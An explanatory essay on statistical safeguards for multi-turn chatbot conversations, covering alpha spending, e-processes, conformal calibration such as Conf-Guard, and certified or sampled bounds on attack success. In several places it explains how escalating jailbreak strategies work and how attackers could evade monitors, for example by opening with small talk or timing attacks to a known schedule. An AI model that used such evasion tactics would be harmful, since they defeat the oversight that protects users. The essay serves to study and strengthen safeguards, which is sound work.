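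Finally, the operator chooses a response to an alarm, such as passing the conversation to a stricter model. The 1% allowance limits the share of harmless conversations that ever trigger this response. It covers only the first alarm in each conversation, so if the conversation continues under the same test, later alarms need a separate allowance.

If the block scores are independent and normally distributed, the two spending functions give these boundaries:

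| Look after turn | Pocock-type: spent so far | Pocock-type: boundary for Z | O'Brien–Fleming-type: spent so far | O'Brien–Fleming-type: boundary for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36% | 2.7 | nearly 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.62% | 2.7 | 0.027% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 0.83% | 2.7 | 0.29% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1% | 2.7 | 1% | 2.4 |

At turn 5, the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would stop about one harmless conversation in four million, but it would also stop very few attacks. The next table shows how often each schedule raises an alarm before the harmful reply. "Strong" evidence raises a block's average score by 3 standard deviations, and "moderate" evidence raises it by 1.5.

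| Attack | Pocock-type | O'Brien–Fleming-type |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: strong evidence in turns 1–5, harmful reply at turn 6 | 62% | 2% |
| Slow: moderate evidence throughout, harmful reply at turn 21 | 66% | 74% |
| Late: strong evidence only in turns 16–20, harmful reply at turn 21 | 12% | 19% |

The O'Brien–Fleming type does better on slow attacks only if the harm comes at the very end. If the harmful reply comes at turn 11, the O'Brien–Fleming type catches 9% of them and the Pocock type catches 30%. Clinical trials can wait because a treatment's benefit will still be there at the last look. In the DeepContext test, the median attack lasted seven turns, so an allowance saved for turn 20 would often be unspent when the attack ended.

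Both schedules do badly on late attacks, mainly because Zₖ averages five suspicious turns with fifteen harmless ones. Scoring only the latest block would raise detection of the late attack to 53% with Pocock-type spending and 71% with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. But detection of the slow attack would fall to 33% and 27%, because the safeguard would no longer add up evidence from earlier blocks. The spending function sets how many false alarms each look may cause, so changing it can't make up for a statistic that is poorly suited to the attack.

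Spacing out the looks also delays detection, since a harmful reply at turn 3 goes untested until the first look. Looking after every turn removes this delay and, judging by Pocock's figures, makes each test moderately stricter. Quadrupling the looks from 5 to 20 roughly halves the permitted level per look, from 1.58% to 0.75%.

### What a dialogue lacks

The example assumed that the conversation would last 20 turns. DeMets and Lan stress that a spending function doesn't need a fixed number of looks, but it does need at least an estimate of the information fraction. A properly designed trial can estimate that fraction because it has a target number of patients or deaths. At turn 5 of a conversation, nobody knows whether a quarter of it is over, as it would be if the conversation lasted 20 turns, or only a fortieth, as it would be if it lasted 200.

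If the operator plans for 20 turns and the conversation stops sooner, part of the allowance goes unused. Suppose 90% of harmless conversations end just after turn 5 and the rest reach turn 20. The Pocock-type schedule then interrupts about 0.42% of harmless conversations, and the O'Brien–Fleming type about 0.1%. The operator was willing to interrupt 1%, and could have caught more attacks by using the full allowance.

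A conversation that passes turn 20 has no allowance left. The operator can end the conversation, stop checking it or give it another 1%. Renewing the allowance every 20 turns permits a false-alarm rate of up to 10% over 200 turns, the same limit as in the CUSUM example.

Turns are also a poor measure of information. Each patient in a trial contributes roughly the same amount, and survival trials count deaths because deaths provide the evidence. In a chat, one turn may be "thanks" and the next a page of chemistry. An operator can still spend the allowance by turn number, since any schedule chosen in advance is valid, but can't assume that the first 10 turns contain half the evidence in the first 20.

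The boundaries depend on how the statistics at different looks vary together. For many trials, this can be derived from theory. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, describe the usual assumption that the statistics are jointly normal, at least approximately. The correlation between looks j and k is then √(Iⱼ/Iₖ), where Iⱼ is the smaller amount of information. Moderation scores have no such standard distribution. Many are near zero, with occasional large values, and neighbouring turns tend to be about the same topic.

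An operator with enough data can set the boundaries from past conversations instead of from theory. Suppose it has 100,000 harmless conversations of at least 20 turns. For Pocock-type spending, the operator sets the boundary at turn 5 so that 357 of them cross it, removes those, and sets the boundary at turn 10 so that 263 more cross. It repeats this for 208 crossings at turn 15 and 172 at turn 20. This method handles any correlation between turns, as long as future conversations resemble past ones. It works less well for O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, which would allow no crossings at turn 5 and only 27 at turn 10. With so few, the true rate at turn 10 could be off by a fifth or more by chance alone.

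With less data, the operator can treat the amount spent at each look as a separate Bonferroni share. The operator then needs the false-alarm rate at each look, but not the joint distribution across looks. This avoids an assumption that dialogue probably violates and raises the boundary only slightly. In the normal example, the boundary at turn 20 rises from 2.7 to 2.9 for the Pocock type and from 2.4 to 2.5 for the O'Brien–Fleming type.

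Lan and DeMets's boundaries assume that the evidence doesn't determine when the monitor looks. An operator might break this assumption to save money, by running an expensive monitor only when a cheap filter finds something odd. According to DeMets and Lan, someone trying hard to abuse a spending function in this way can double the false-positive rate, though the effect is much smaller with the usual functions. Fixing a separate Bonferroni share for each turn avoids the problem, because skipping a look can only reduce the number of false alarms.

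### Conversations without a maximum length

An allowance can last forever if the amounts for successive turns add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so an operator can allow

αₖ = 6α/(π²k²)

at turn k and never spend more than α. The table shows the result for α = 1% when the safeguard gives each turn its own z-score. The last column is the probability of flagging a message whose average score is 3 standard deviations above the harmless average.

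| Turn | Allowed at this turn | Left for all later turns | Boundary for the turn's score | Strong attack message flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 0.39% | 2.5 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.024% | 0.11% | 3.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.0061% | 0.058% | 3.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0015% | 0.030% | 4.2 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.00006% | 0.0060% | 4.9 | 3% |

By turn 20, the safeguard has spent 97% of the allowance, including well over half on the first message. An attacker who opens with 19 turns of small talk then faces a much weaker check. A series whose terms shrink more slowly would help somewhat, but the terms of any series with a finite sum must approach zero.

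The operator could also look less often as the conversation goes on. With looks at turns 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on, turn 20 is only the third look, and its false-alarm allowance under the same series is 0.068%, about 44 times as much as before. But an attack that begins at turn 21 would go unexamined until turn 40.

Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, propose another way to monitor tests that have no maximum length: requiring a significant result at several looks before acting. Each look can then use a less strict threshold. For example, if harmless conversations average 0.02 false flags each, at most 1% of them can have two or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. A safeguard that waits for a second flag can therefore allow twice as many false flags at every turn as one that acts on the first. This helps against attackers who keep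 trying, but not against a harmful request that succeeds the first time.

### The constant boundary of an e-process

An e-process needs no schedule. With α = 1%, its boundary is a wealth of 100 at every turn. This constant boundary for wealth corresponds to a boundary for z that changes over the turns, so it does not contradict Lan and DeMets's point that under continuous looking a z-score is certain to cross any constant boundary, however high.

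In the four-look example, suppose the bettor expects the moderate evidence of the slow attack, 1.5 standard deviations per block. After k blocks, wealth reaches 100 when

Zₖ ≥ ln(100)/(1.5√k) + 0.75√k.

The boundary for Z falls from 3.8 at turn 5 to 3.0 at turn 20, then rises to 3.3 at turn 50 and 5.2 at turn 200. The later rise protects harmless users in very long conversations. It requires no decision about how to spend α, though the choice of bet determines when the boundary is lowest.

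The e-process boundary is higher than the Pocock-type one at all four looks, so it catches fewer attacks. It catches 21% of the fast attacks, 51% of the slow ones and 6% of the late ones. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar drop in detection in simulated trials with 20 looks and a 2.5% limit on false positives. An O'Brien–Fleming-like boundary detected a real benefit 86.1% of the time and an e-process 72.3%. The e-process had a false-positive rate of 1.2%, about half the limit.

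They also report that the e-process easily outperforms the competing boundary when researchers check the data after every pair of patients. In that comparison, however, the boundary had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, well over the limit, and still detected only 10% of real benefits. It was probably miscalibrated, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better for frequent checks.

For a product that caps conversations at 20 turns, a spending function is likely to catch more attacks than an e-process at the same false-alarm rate. If conversations can run to hundreds of turns, the e-process is easier to justify, provided the operator can construct fair bets. Unlike the series above, which judges each turn by its own score, the e-process can accumulate weak evidence. Late attacks remain hard to detect unless the operator adds restarts.

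### Less alpha means less caution

In alpha spending, the risk budget consists of permitted false alarms. Giving a turn a larger share of the budget allows a lower boundary, so the safeguard acts on weaker evidence. At a turn with almost no allowance, almost nothing will trigger an alarm. The phrase "risk budget" wrongly suggests that a turn with a small share gets more careful treatment.

An operator who worries about the opening of a conversation should therefore spend more α there, and one who worries about long conversations should save some for later. The convergent series spends most of its allowance early, which is the opposite of what long conversations seem to need. In the simulations by Salmani and Lewis, replies became much less safe between the first turn and the 51st, by which time the series has spent nearly 99% of its allowance. Some methods for long sequences of tests regain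 part of the allowance as they go, but a standard spending function does not.

Alpha spending also doesn't limit how many attacks are missed. A safeguard that ignored the conversation and interrupted a random 1% of users, at turns drawn from the Pocock-type schedule, would follow the schedule exactly but catch at most 1% of attacks. The detection rates in the tables above depend on assumptions about how suspicious attacks look. If attacks looked less suspicious, all of those rates would fall, but the 1% limit on false alarms would still hold.

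For a fixed α, the operator can choose the schedule that catches the most attacks. Lan and DeMets left open which spending function is best and suggested searching for one numerically. For dialogue, the search would need data on when attacks succeed and how strong the evidence is by then. If most succeed within seven turns, the best schedule will be closer to Pocock's than to O'Brien and Fleming's. Attackers who learn the schedule can change their timing, which would change the best schedule.

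Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) question whether an error rate is the right thing to fix. In *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on website experiments at Amazon, they argue that methods built around error rates leave out the cost of running an experiment longer and the harm it may do to customers in the meantime. Each week, their system instead estimates the total benefit of stopping or continuing, until the experiment reaches a maximum length.

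Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is malicious and a missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Interrupting is then worthwhile once the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 100, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. If a missed attack is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio has to reach about 100, the same boundary as an e-process with α = 1%. This crude calculation ignores the option of waiting for more evidence and doesn't limit how many harmless users get interrupted. But to use it, the operator must state how many false alarms one missed attack is worth, which the choice of α leaves unstated.

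## Limiting the share of attacks that get through

Alpha spending limits false alarms but not missed attacks. An operator who worries more about attacks can apply the guarantee to malicious conversations instead, by making the null hypothesis "this conversation is an attack". The budget is then the allowed attack success rate, say 5%.

A guarantee about the share of attacks that get through has to specify which attacks it covers. An operator can base it on a sample of past attacks, the worst case within a narrow class of attacks, or conversations drawn at random by a stated procedure, and these support quite different claims.

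### Choosing a threshold from past attacks

Conformal calibration uses labelled past cases to set a threshold so that a chosen success rate holds for a new case of the same kind. Suppose an operator has recordings of 99 attacks and a score that rises with suspicion. The operator records each attack's peak, which is the highest score up to and including the first harmful reply. A safeguard that scores each reply before the user sees it stops an attack in time if the attack's peak reaches the threshold.

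To stop 95% of attacks, the operator sets the threshold at the 95th-highest of the 99 peaks. A new attack's peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It reaches the threshold in 95 of them, so the safeguard stops the attack with probability 95%.

This argument uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be probabilities or likelihood ratios, and the turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. In the earlier example of the nurses, a wrong model of harmless users invalidated the SPRT's error rate. Conformal calibration doesn't use such a model. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new attack with any of the recorded ones wouldn't change their joint distribution.

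For n recorded attacks and a target γ, the threshold is the kth-highest peak, where k is (n + 1)γ rounded up. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, k is 16, but there are only 15 peaks, so the safeguard has to stop every conversation. A useful threshold requires at least 19 recorded attacks for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

### Conf-Guard

Conf-Guard, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, applies this method to whole conversations. In their notation low scores signal danger, but the formulas here reverse the sign so that high scores do. Let sₜ be the score at turn t of a conversation with T turns, and let λ be the threshold. The last turn that the user sees is

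τ(λ) = (first t with sₜ ≥ λ) − 1, or T if no score reaches λ.

The subtraction is there because the safeguard withholds the reply that triggers it. Let τ\* be the last turn before the first harmful reply, or T if the model never gives one. The safeguard acts in time if τ(λ) ≤ τ\*. Calibration picks the highest λ for which

(number of the n recorded attacks with τ(λ) ≤ τ\*) ≥ (n + 1)γ.

The theorem states that if the recorded attacks and the new one are exchangeable, and nobody used them to choose the score, then

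P(τ(λ) ≤ τ\* for the new attack) ≥ γ.

The attack success rate is therefore at most 1 − γ. Attacks that the model refuses on its own count towards γ, so the operator may need to stop only a few more to reach a modest target.

The score can be an existing classifier's output, the distance from a collection of harmless turns, or the sum of the two. Conf-Guard can also give each score its own threshold and stop the conversation when either threshold is reached, or only when both are. The distance score and most of the classifiers look only at the current turn, so with them Conf-Guard sets an error rate for the whole conversation without accumulating evidence. If one attack in ten consists entirely of turns that look ordinary, a target of catching 95% of attacks forces the threshold down until ordinary turns reach it. The attack success rate then stays within its limit, but harmless conversations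 are stopped too.

The theorem would also hold for a score that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM total. Calibrating that total on past attacks would avoid the assumptions of independence and known distributions that Wald's boundaries require.

### An attacker and a responder

Zhang and colleagues needed attacks with a label on every turn to test Conf-Guard, so they built a benchmark using pairs of language models. One model, the Attacker, gets a malicious objective, a number of turns, one of ten topics and one of 13 published attack strategies. The other, the Responder, plays the chatbot and labels each of its own replies as harmful or not. Google's Gemini models generated one set of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT models generated another. A third set uses messages that human red-teamers (people hired to attack a model) wrote for an earlier dataset. Gemini supplied the replies to these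 messages, and real chats from the WildChat collection served as the harmless conversations.

Each set has two versions. In one, the Responder behaves as usual. In the other, it is instructed to comply with the final request of an attack, so that the results depend less on the model's own refusals.

The table shows attack success rates when each safeguard halts 5% of harmless conversations. The last column is the limit 1 − γ that corresponds to Conf-Guard's threshold.

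| Attacks | Responder | Llama Guard 3, no history | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard | Conf-Guard's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | compliant | 47.6% | 73.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini | usual | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT | compliant | 28.4% | 59.1% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT | usual | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
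| Human-written | compliant | 68.5% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 55.5% |
| Human-written | usual | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% | 42.5% |

In the first row, Conf-Guard lets through far fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3, but most of that gap comes from using a better classifier. The selected version builds on WildGuard, which let through 13.0% of attacks by itself. With 208 attacks in the test, the difference between that and Conf-Guard's 12.5% is one conversation.

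The distance score makes a clearer difference when the classifier is poor. Attacks succeeded 47.6% of the time against Llama Guard 3 without conversation history, and Conf-Guard cut this to 30.8%. In this case, the version of Conf-Guard selected on the validation data used only the distance score, without Llama Guard's output.

With the usual Responder, the number of successful human-written attacks fell from 27 to 17 out of 86 (31.4% to 19.8%). The 5% false refusal rate corresponds to about four harmless conversations. The harmless conversations come from a different collection than the attacks, which may make the distance score look better than it is.

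The guaranteed limit for these attacks, 42.5%, is much weaker than the observed result of 19.8%. About 51% of them succeed with no safeguard, so the guarantee is only a small improvement. The selected version stops a conversation only when both the classifier and the distance score have reached their thresholds. Each threshold may miss up to 21.25% of attacks, and the total would be 42.5% if they missed entirely different ones. The observed result suggests that they mostly miss the same attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe a correction that accounts for such overlap and can give a less cautious rule.

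A stricter limit on false refusals removes most of the benefit. With a 1% limit, which allows practically no false refusals among 86 harmless conversations, the same version let through 44.2% of the human-written attacks.

The safeguard can also decide before the model writes a reply, which saves computation. With WildGuard and 5% false refusals, harmful replies then reached the user in 33.7% of the human-written attacks. In this setting, GPT-4.1, which read the conversation so far with a moderation prompt, let the first malicious request through in 26.7% of attacks, compared with 40.7% for Conf-Guard at a similar false refusal rate. Conf-Guard did better than GPT-4.1 in every other comparison. Conversation history may matter more when the safeguard can't see the reply, but one result on 86 attacks is weak evidence for this.

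All these rates depend on what counts as harmful. In one example from the benchmark, the user asks about unorthodox ways teams and fans have unsettled their opponents. The reply mentions fireworks outside the visiting team's hotel and a coach who turned off the hot water, and it is labelled a successful attack. Conf-Guard stops the conversation there. Most of the other classifiers raise an alarm two to four turns later, as the questions become more serious, including one about spreading fabricated private information. Those alarms are too late under the benchmark's rules, but many operators would prefer them. Three people checked a tenth of the attacks in the compliant sets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels on average, so the labels are consistent, though strict.

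### What the 5% is an average of

A developer who uses Conf-Guard with γ = 95% can claim that, on average, at most 5% of attacks like the recorded ones will produce harmful help. The average covers both the choice of recorded attacks and the new attack. But an operator calibrates only once, so the resulting threshold may let through a larger or smaller share of attacks than average.

With 19 recorded attacks, the threshold is the lowest peak, and in about one sample in seven it stops fewer than 90% of new attacks. With 416 recorded attacks, the number in four of the six sets, the threshold stops fewer than 93% of new attacks in about 3% of samples. These figures assume that no two peaks are equal.

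The guarantee also applies only to the average across kinds of attack. Suppose that 90% of attacks use a method that the safeguard always stops, and 10% use a method that it stops half the time. The safeguard stops 95% of attacks overall, which meets the guarantee, but anyone who knows the second method has a 50% chance of success in each conversation.

Halting every conversation would meet the target for missed attacks, so the operator also has to check the false refusal rate. One way is to calibrate again on harmless conversations, which gives the lowest acceptable threshold, just as calibrating on attacks gives the highest. If the lowest does not exceed the highest, any threshold in that range meets both targets. Otherwise the operator needs a better score or looser targets.

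### Attacks unlike the recorded ones

Exchangeability applies to conversations, not to the turns within them, so attackers may change tactics mid-conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could hire randomly chosen red teams and calibrate on recordings of their attempts. This works partly because Conf-Guard acts only by ending the conversation. Until then, an attacker sees what the recorded attackers saw. If Conf-Guard refused single messages and let the user continue, attackers would react to the refusals, and recordings made without the safeguard would no longer represent them.

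But real attackers aren't a random sample of the developer's red teams. To test whether the guarantee holds when the attacks differ, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested on the other three. Two of these, Crescendo and Foot in the Door, start with innocent requests and escalate. The third, ActorAttack, approaches the harmful subject through people or things connected with it. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the underlying classifier was Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads only the user's messages.

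This is a fairly mild test, because the same model wrote both sets of attacks, on the same ten topics, and the held-out strategies were already public. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios for attacks on AI agents, suggests that the choice of attacker model matters too. Pooling three attacker models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best single one. A developer who calibrates on one attacker model may therefore have no examples of many attacks that would work.

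If 20% of future attacks use a new method that the safeguard always misses, a safeguard designed to catch 95% of attacks would catch only 76%. Statistical methods can reweight the recorded cases to resemble the new ones, but they require some idea of how the two differ. Zhang and colleagues leave these methods to future work. Attacks deliberately adapted to the safeguard are even harder to correct for, because the attackers choose how the new cases differ from the recorded ones.

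### The worst case over several turns

A guarantee that held for every attacker would avoid the question of whether the sample is representative. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to build one from a guarantee for single turns. Let p be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, taken over every safe state the conversation might be in and every message the attacker is allowed to send. Then

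P(all k turns are safe) ≥ pᵏ.

The proof multiplies conditional probabilities. If the conversation is still safe when it reaches turn t, then turn t is safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker did earlier. The earlier calculation for 20 tries against a 95% filter gave the same 0.95²⁰ = 36%, but it assumed the tries were independent. This bound doesn't need that assumption, because p holds even in the worst state the history could produce.

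The bound shrinks quickly as the number of turns grows. At p = 0.95, a developer who wants at least 90% safety can allow only two turns, since 0.95² is 90.25% and 0.95³ is 85.7%. Raising p to 0.99 allows 10 turns, and raising it to 0.999 allows 105.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no better bound holds for every system. Their example is a chatbot without memory, in which each turn is safe with probability p regardless of earlier turns, so the probability of k safe turns is exactly pᵏ. A developer must therefore know more about a system to promise a better bound, though real chatbots may not deteriorate this fast.

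The memoryless case resembles some real tests. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the defending model treats each round as a new interaction, while the attacker learns from earlier replies. Attack success was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. A constant success rate of 0.6–1.4% per round would produce the same 15-round totals.

A property that Liu and colleagues call safety persistence might improve on pᵏ. They represent the state of a conversation as a point in space, with a safety margin equal to its distance from the unsafe region. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.98, for instance, a system has at least a 98% chance at each turn of staying safe and losing no more than a tenth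 of its margin. The probability of k safe turns is then at least βᵏ.

Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement when β is greater than p, but their definitions make that impossible. A turn can't be more likely to be safe and keep most of its margin than to be safe. They estimated β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 in their experiments on Llama 2, but the small apparent gain probably comes from how they estimated the two numbers.

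Their other idea, dividing conversations into regions, can help in principle. If turns within a region are 98% safe and moves between regions are only 70% safe, a 20-turn conversation with at most three such moves is safe with probability at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. The bound from the worst turn alone would be at most 0.7²⁰, less than 0.1%. But attackers choose their messages, and one who could move between regions at every turn would bring the bound back down.

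Even with these refinements, the certified safety figures are low, though the rates observed in simulated escalating attacks were higher in every case. GPT-4o, the best of six older models, had a certified safety of 55% over five turns and 32% over ten, compared with observed rates of 78% and 62%. Llama 2 had a certified safety of 36% over five turns and 2% over twenty, compared with observed rates of 55% and 22%.

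The certificate also covers very little of what attackers do. It applies only to messages within five single-character edits of a reference message, such as a request about picking a "lok" instead of a lock. Rewording the request takes more edits than that, and splitting it into innocent questions changes the conversation completely. The limit comes from the method for certifying single turns, which makes random small edits to a message and checks the replies. Nobody has a comparable method for covering every message with a similar meaning. The escalating attacks in the experiments stayed above the bound, but they fall outside the certificate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that result.

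The experiments also differ from the definition in that they estimate how often sampled edits get a safe reply, while the definition concerns the worst permitted edit. A developer could therefore claim, at most, that random typing errors in particular messages are unlikely to make the model unsafe within a few turns.

### Certifying conversations drawn at random

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines a way of generating conversations at random and bounds the probability that one of them makes the model produce something catastrophic. It uses this probability instead of the worst case because almost any model will produce something catastrophic in some conversation.

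For each harmful target, such as how to make a particular weapon, they collect 100 related but less harmful questions. They link questions that are close in meaning without being near-duplicates. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, which they draw in one of four ways:

- at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak prompt to each question
- along the links, so that each question relates to the one before
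- along the links, with a last question close to the harmful target
- adaptively, usually moving towards the target after an answer and away from it after a refusal

They draw 50 sequences for each target and method, send them to the model, and have GPT-4o judge whether any reply reveals the target. They then use the number of successes to calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every success probability that the count doesn't rule out, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The table shows the median intervals for 40 cybercrime targets.

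| Model | Random, some jailbreak prompts | Linked questions | Linked, ending near the target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

How the questions are sampled matters a great deal, and the effect differs between models. Jailbreak prompts worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to a sequence of related questions. A certificate for one sampling method is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do under another, and weaker still for an attacker who plans their questions.

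Wang and colleagues argue that fixed test sets understate the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower end of the interval exceeded the success rate of single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of target and method. Some of this difference comes from repetition, since a sequence gives the model several chances to fail. When the comparison is with fixed sequences of five questions, the count drops to 22 for DeepSeek-R1 and is 2 for gpt-oss-120b, which chance could easily explain.

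With 50 samples, even a model that never fails gets an upper limit of 7% on the share of attacks that get through. To certify a rate below 1%, a developer would need about 370 sampled conversations without a successful attack, and a judge accurate enough to measure a rate that low.

The same calculation can check a safeguard after calibration. Conf-Guard's guarantee holds on average over possible thresholds, whereas a fresh sample of attacks tests the one threshold the operator will use. From that sample, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the attack success rate lies in a stated range for attacks generated by the same procedure. For example, 17 successes in 86 human-written attacks are compatible with a true rate as high as 30%.

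### How long until the first harmful reply

A developer might also ask how many turns a conversation lasts before something goes wrong. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) develops calibrated bounds on when an event, which could be the first harmful reply, occurs in a multi-turn interaction.

Suppose a developer runs each of 99 test attacks until it succeeds and records how many turns it took. By the same reasoning about ranks as before, there is at least a 90% chance that the first harmful reply in a new attack of the same kind will come no earlier than the tenth-shortest of these times. If that time is seven turns, the developer can claim that at least 90% of such attacks get no harmful reply in the first six turns.

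Running every attack until it succeeds takes a lot of computation, and some attacks would never succeed. If the developer stops an attack after ten turns without a harmful reply, they know only that success would have taken more than ten turns. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving censored attacks out would make the model look less safe than it is, because only the attacks that succeeded quickly would remain, while counting them as attacks that never succeed would make it look safer than it is.

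The problem gets harder if the developer decides which conversations to continue based on how they are going. A common correction gives more weight to the successes that the developer was less likely to see. If a conversation had a one in four chance of still running at turn 8, a success at that turn counts as four.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* covers this adaptive case. Its method sets how many turns of each conversation to run within a fixed computation allowance, and accounts for the resulting censoring. The "budget" in its title therefore refers to testing, not to permitted errors.

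An operator can use a bound on time, unlike a single attack success rate, to decide when to become more careful. If the bound is seven turns, a filter that uses little compute might be enough for the first six, and the operator could then switch to a monitor that uses more compute. Ending every conversation at that point would also prevent later harm, but it would cut off harmless users who had more to ask.

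## Budgeting harm or disclosed information instead of suspicion

The budgets described so far limit mistakes about which conversations are malicious. An operator can instead limit the total harm that the model's replies risk in a conversation, or the total forbidden information they disclose. A nurse and an attacker who get the same answers use the same amount of their budgets, so the operator doesn't have to tell them apart. But the limit restricts them both, and someone has to decide how much of the budget each answer uses.

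### Dividing a total risk among the turns

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, plan the course of an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. The vehicle should stay close to the bottom, but unpredictable currents could push it into the ground. Its operator wants to limit the probability of losing it on the whole mission, not just at each moment. If δₜ is the permitted probability of a crash at step t, then

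P(crash at any step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

This is the union bound behind the Bonferroni correction, applied to harm instead of false alarms. The shares don't have to be equal. Ono and Williams compare the planner to a racing driver, who saves a lot of time by passing close to the wall at a corner but not on a straight. Their method starts with equal shares, plans a route and finds the steps where the vehicle doesn't need its full share. It moves some of the unused risk to steps where the limit constrains the vehicle, then plans again. No round makes the plan worse, though the final plan may not be the best possible.

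Suppose a chatbot operator allows at most a 1% chance that a ten-turn conversation contains a harmful reply. Eight of the turns are low-risk questions, such as ones about cooking, and a full answer to each has a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The other two are dangerous questions about toxic chemicals. For each of these, the chance is 2% for a full answer, 0.4% for an answer without technical details, and zero for a refusal.

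| Turns | Equal shares | What the model can do | Uneven shares | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cheap | 0.1% each | Answer in full | 0.01% each | Answer in full |
| 2 dangerous | 0.1% each | Refuse | 0.46% each | Answer without details |

With equal shares, the model has to refuse both dangerous questions even though 92% of the allowance goes unused. With uneven shares, it can give a limited answer to both, with a total risk of at most 0.88%. A larger share makes the safeguard more permissive here, the reverse of its effect in alpha spending.

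As with false alarms, the sum can overstate the risk. If the two dangerous turns only go wrong together, the true chance of harm is at most 0.48%. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on power grids, notes that even the best division of shares does not remove this excess caution.

The underwater vehicle's planner has a map of the seafloor, but a chatbot operator doesn't know at turn 3 how many dangerous questions will follow. The operator can instead set the shares during the conversation. The bound still holds if the shares never total more than 1% and each reply's chance of harm, given everything said so far, stays within its share. But the order of the questions then matters. After two limited answers at 0.4% each, only 0.2% is left, so the model has to refuse a third question that it would have answered at the start.

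An operator can also set separate limits for harms of different severity. In a flight-planning example from *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), the aircraft is allowed a 1% chance of failing to complete its planned activities, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A chatbot could similarly have one limit for insulting replies and a far lower one for weapons instructions.

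The hard part is getting the percentages. Ono and Williams calculate the crash risk from a statistical model of the disturbances. A chatbot operator has no comparable model of its users, so it would have to estimate the 0.4% from past conversations, and attackers would look for questions where the estimate is too low.

### Limits on cumulative cost

In later work on landing spacecraft on Mars and the Moon, Ono limits the expected number of failures instead of the chance of any failure. This substitute is cautious because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the expected number of failures. It also makes the problem much like a constrained Markov decision process.

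A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation, which depends only on the current situation and the action. The constrained version adds costs with limits. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to text. The aim is to earn the highest expected reward while keeping every type of cost j within its budget ξⱼ:

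E[Σₜ γᵗ · cⱼ(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξⱼ.

In a dialogue, the situation xₜ could be the transcript so far, and the action aₜ could be the next reply. The reward could be the reply's usefulness, and cⱼ could be one kind of harm. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later harm count for less. With γ = 0.9, harm 20 turns later counts 12% as much, so a conversation-level budget needs γ at or very near 1.

The limit applies only to the average, so a budget of 0.01 harmful replies per conversation still allows one conversation in 1,000 to contain ten of them.

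Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, try to keep every response within its budget. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and controls which text it produces. It starts with a budget d and subtracts the safety cost of each token (a word or part of a word). Without discounting, the remaining budget is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ, with z₀ = d.

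InferenceGuard generates several continuations at each step. In one version, a small network uses the model's internal state to predict which continuations will finish with some budget left. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes the others and continues the search from the best ones. Harm scores are never negative, so a long harmless opening can't create extra leeway, whereas it can in an SPRT without a lower boundary.

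Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rules stays within budget with probability 1 if any policy can. The practical search tries only a limited number of continuations, so its responses can exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses stayed within it for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which did.

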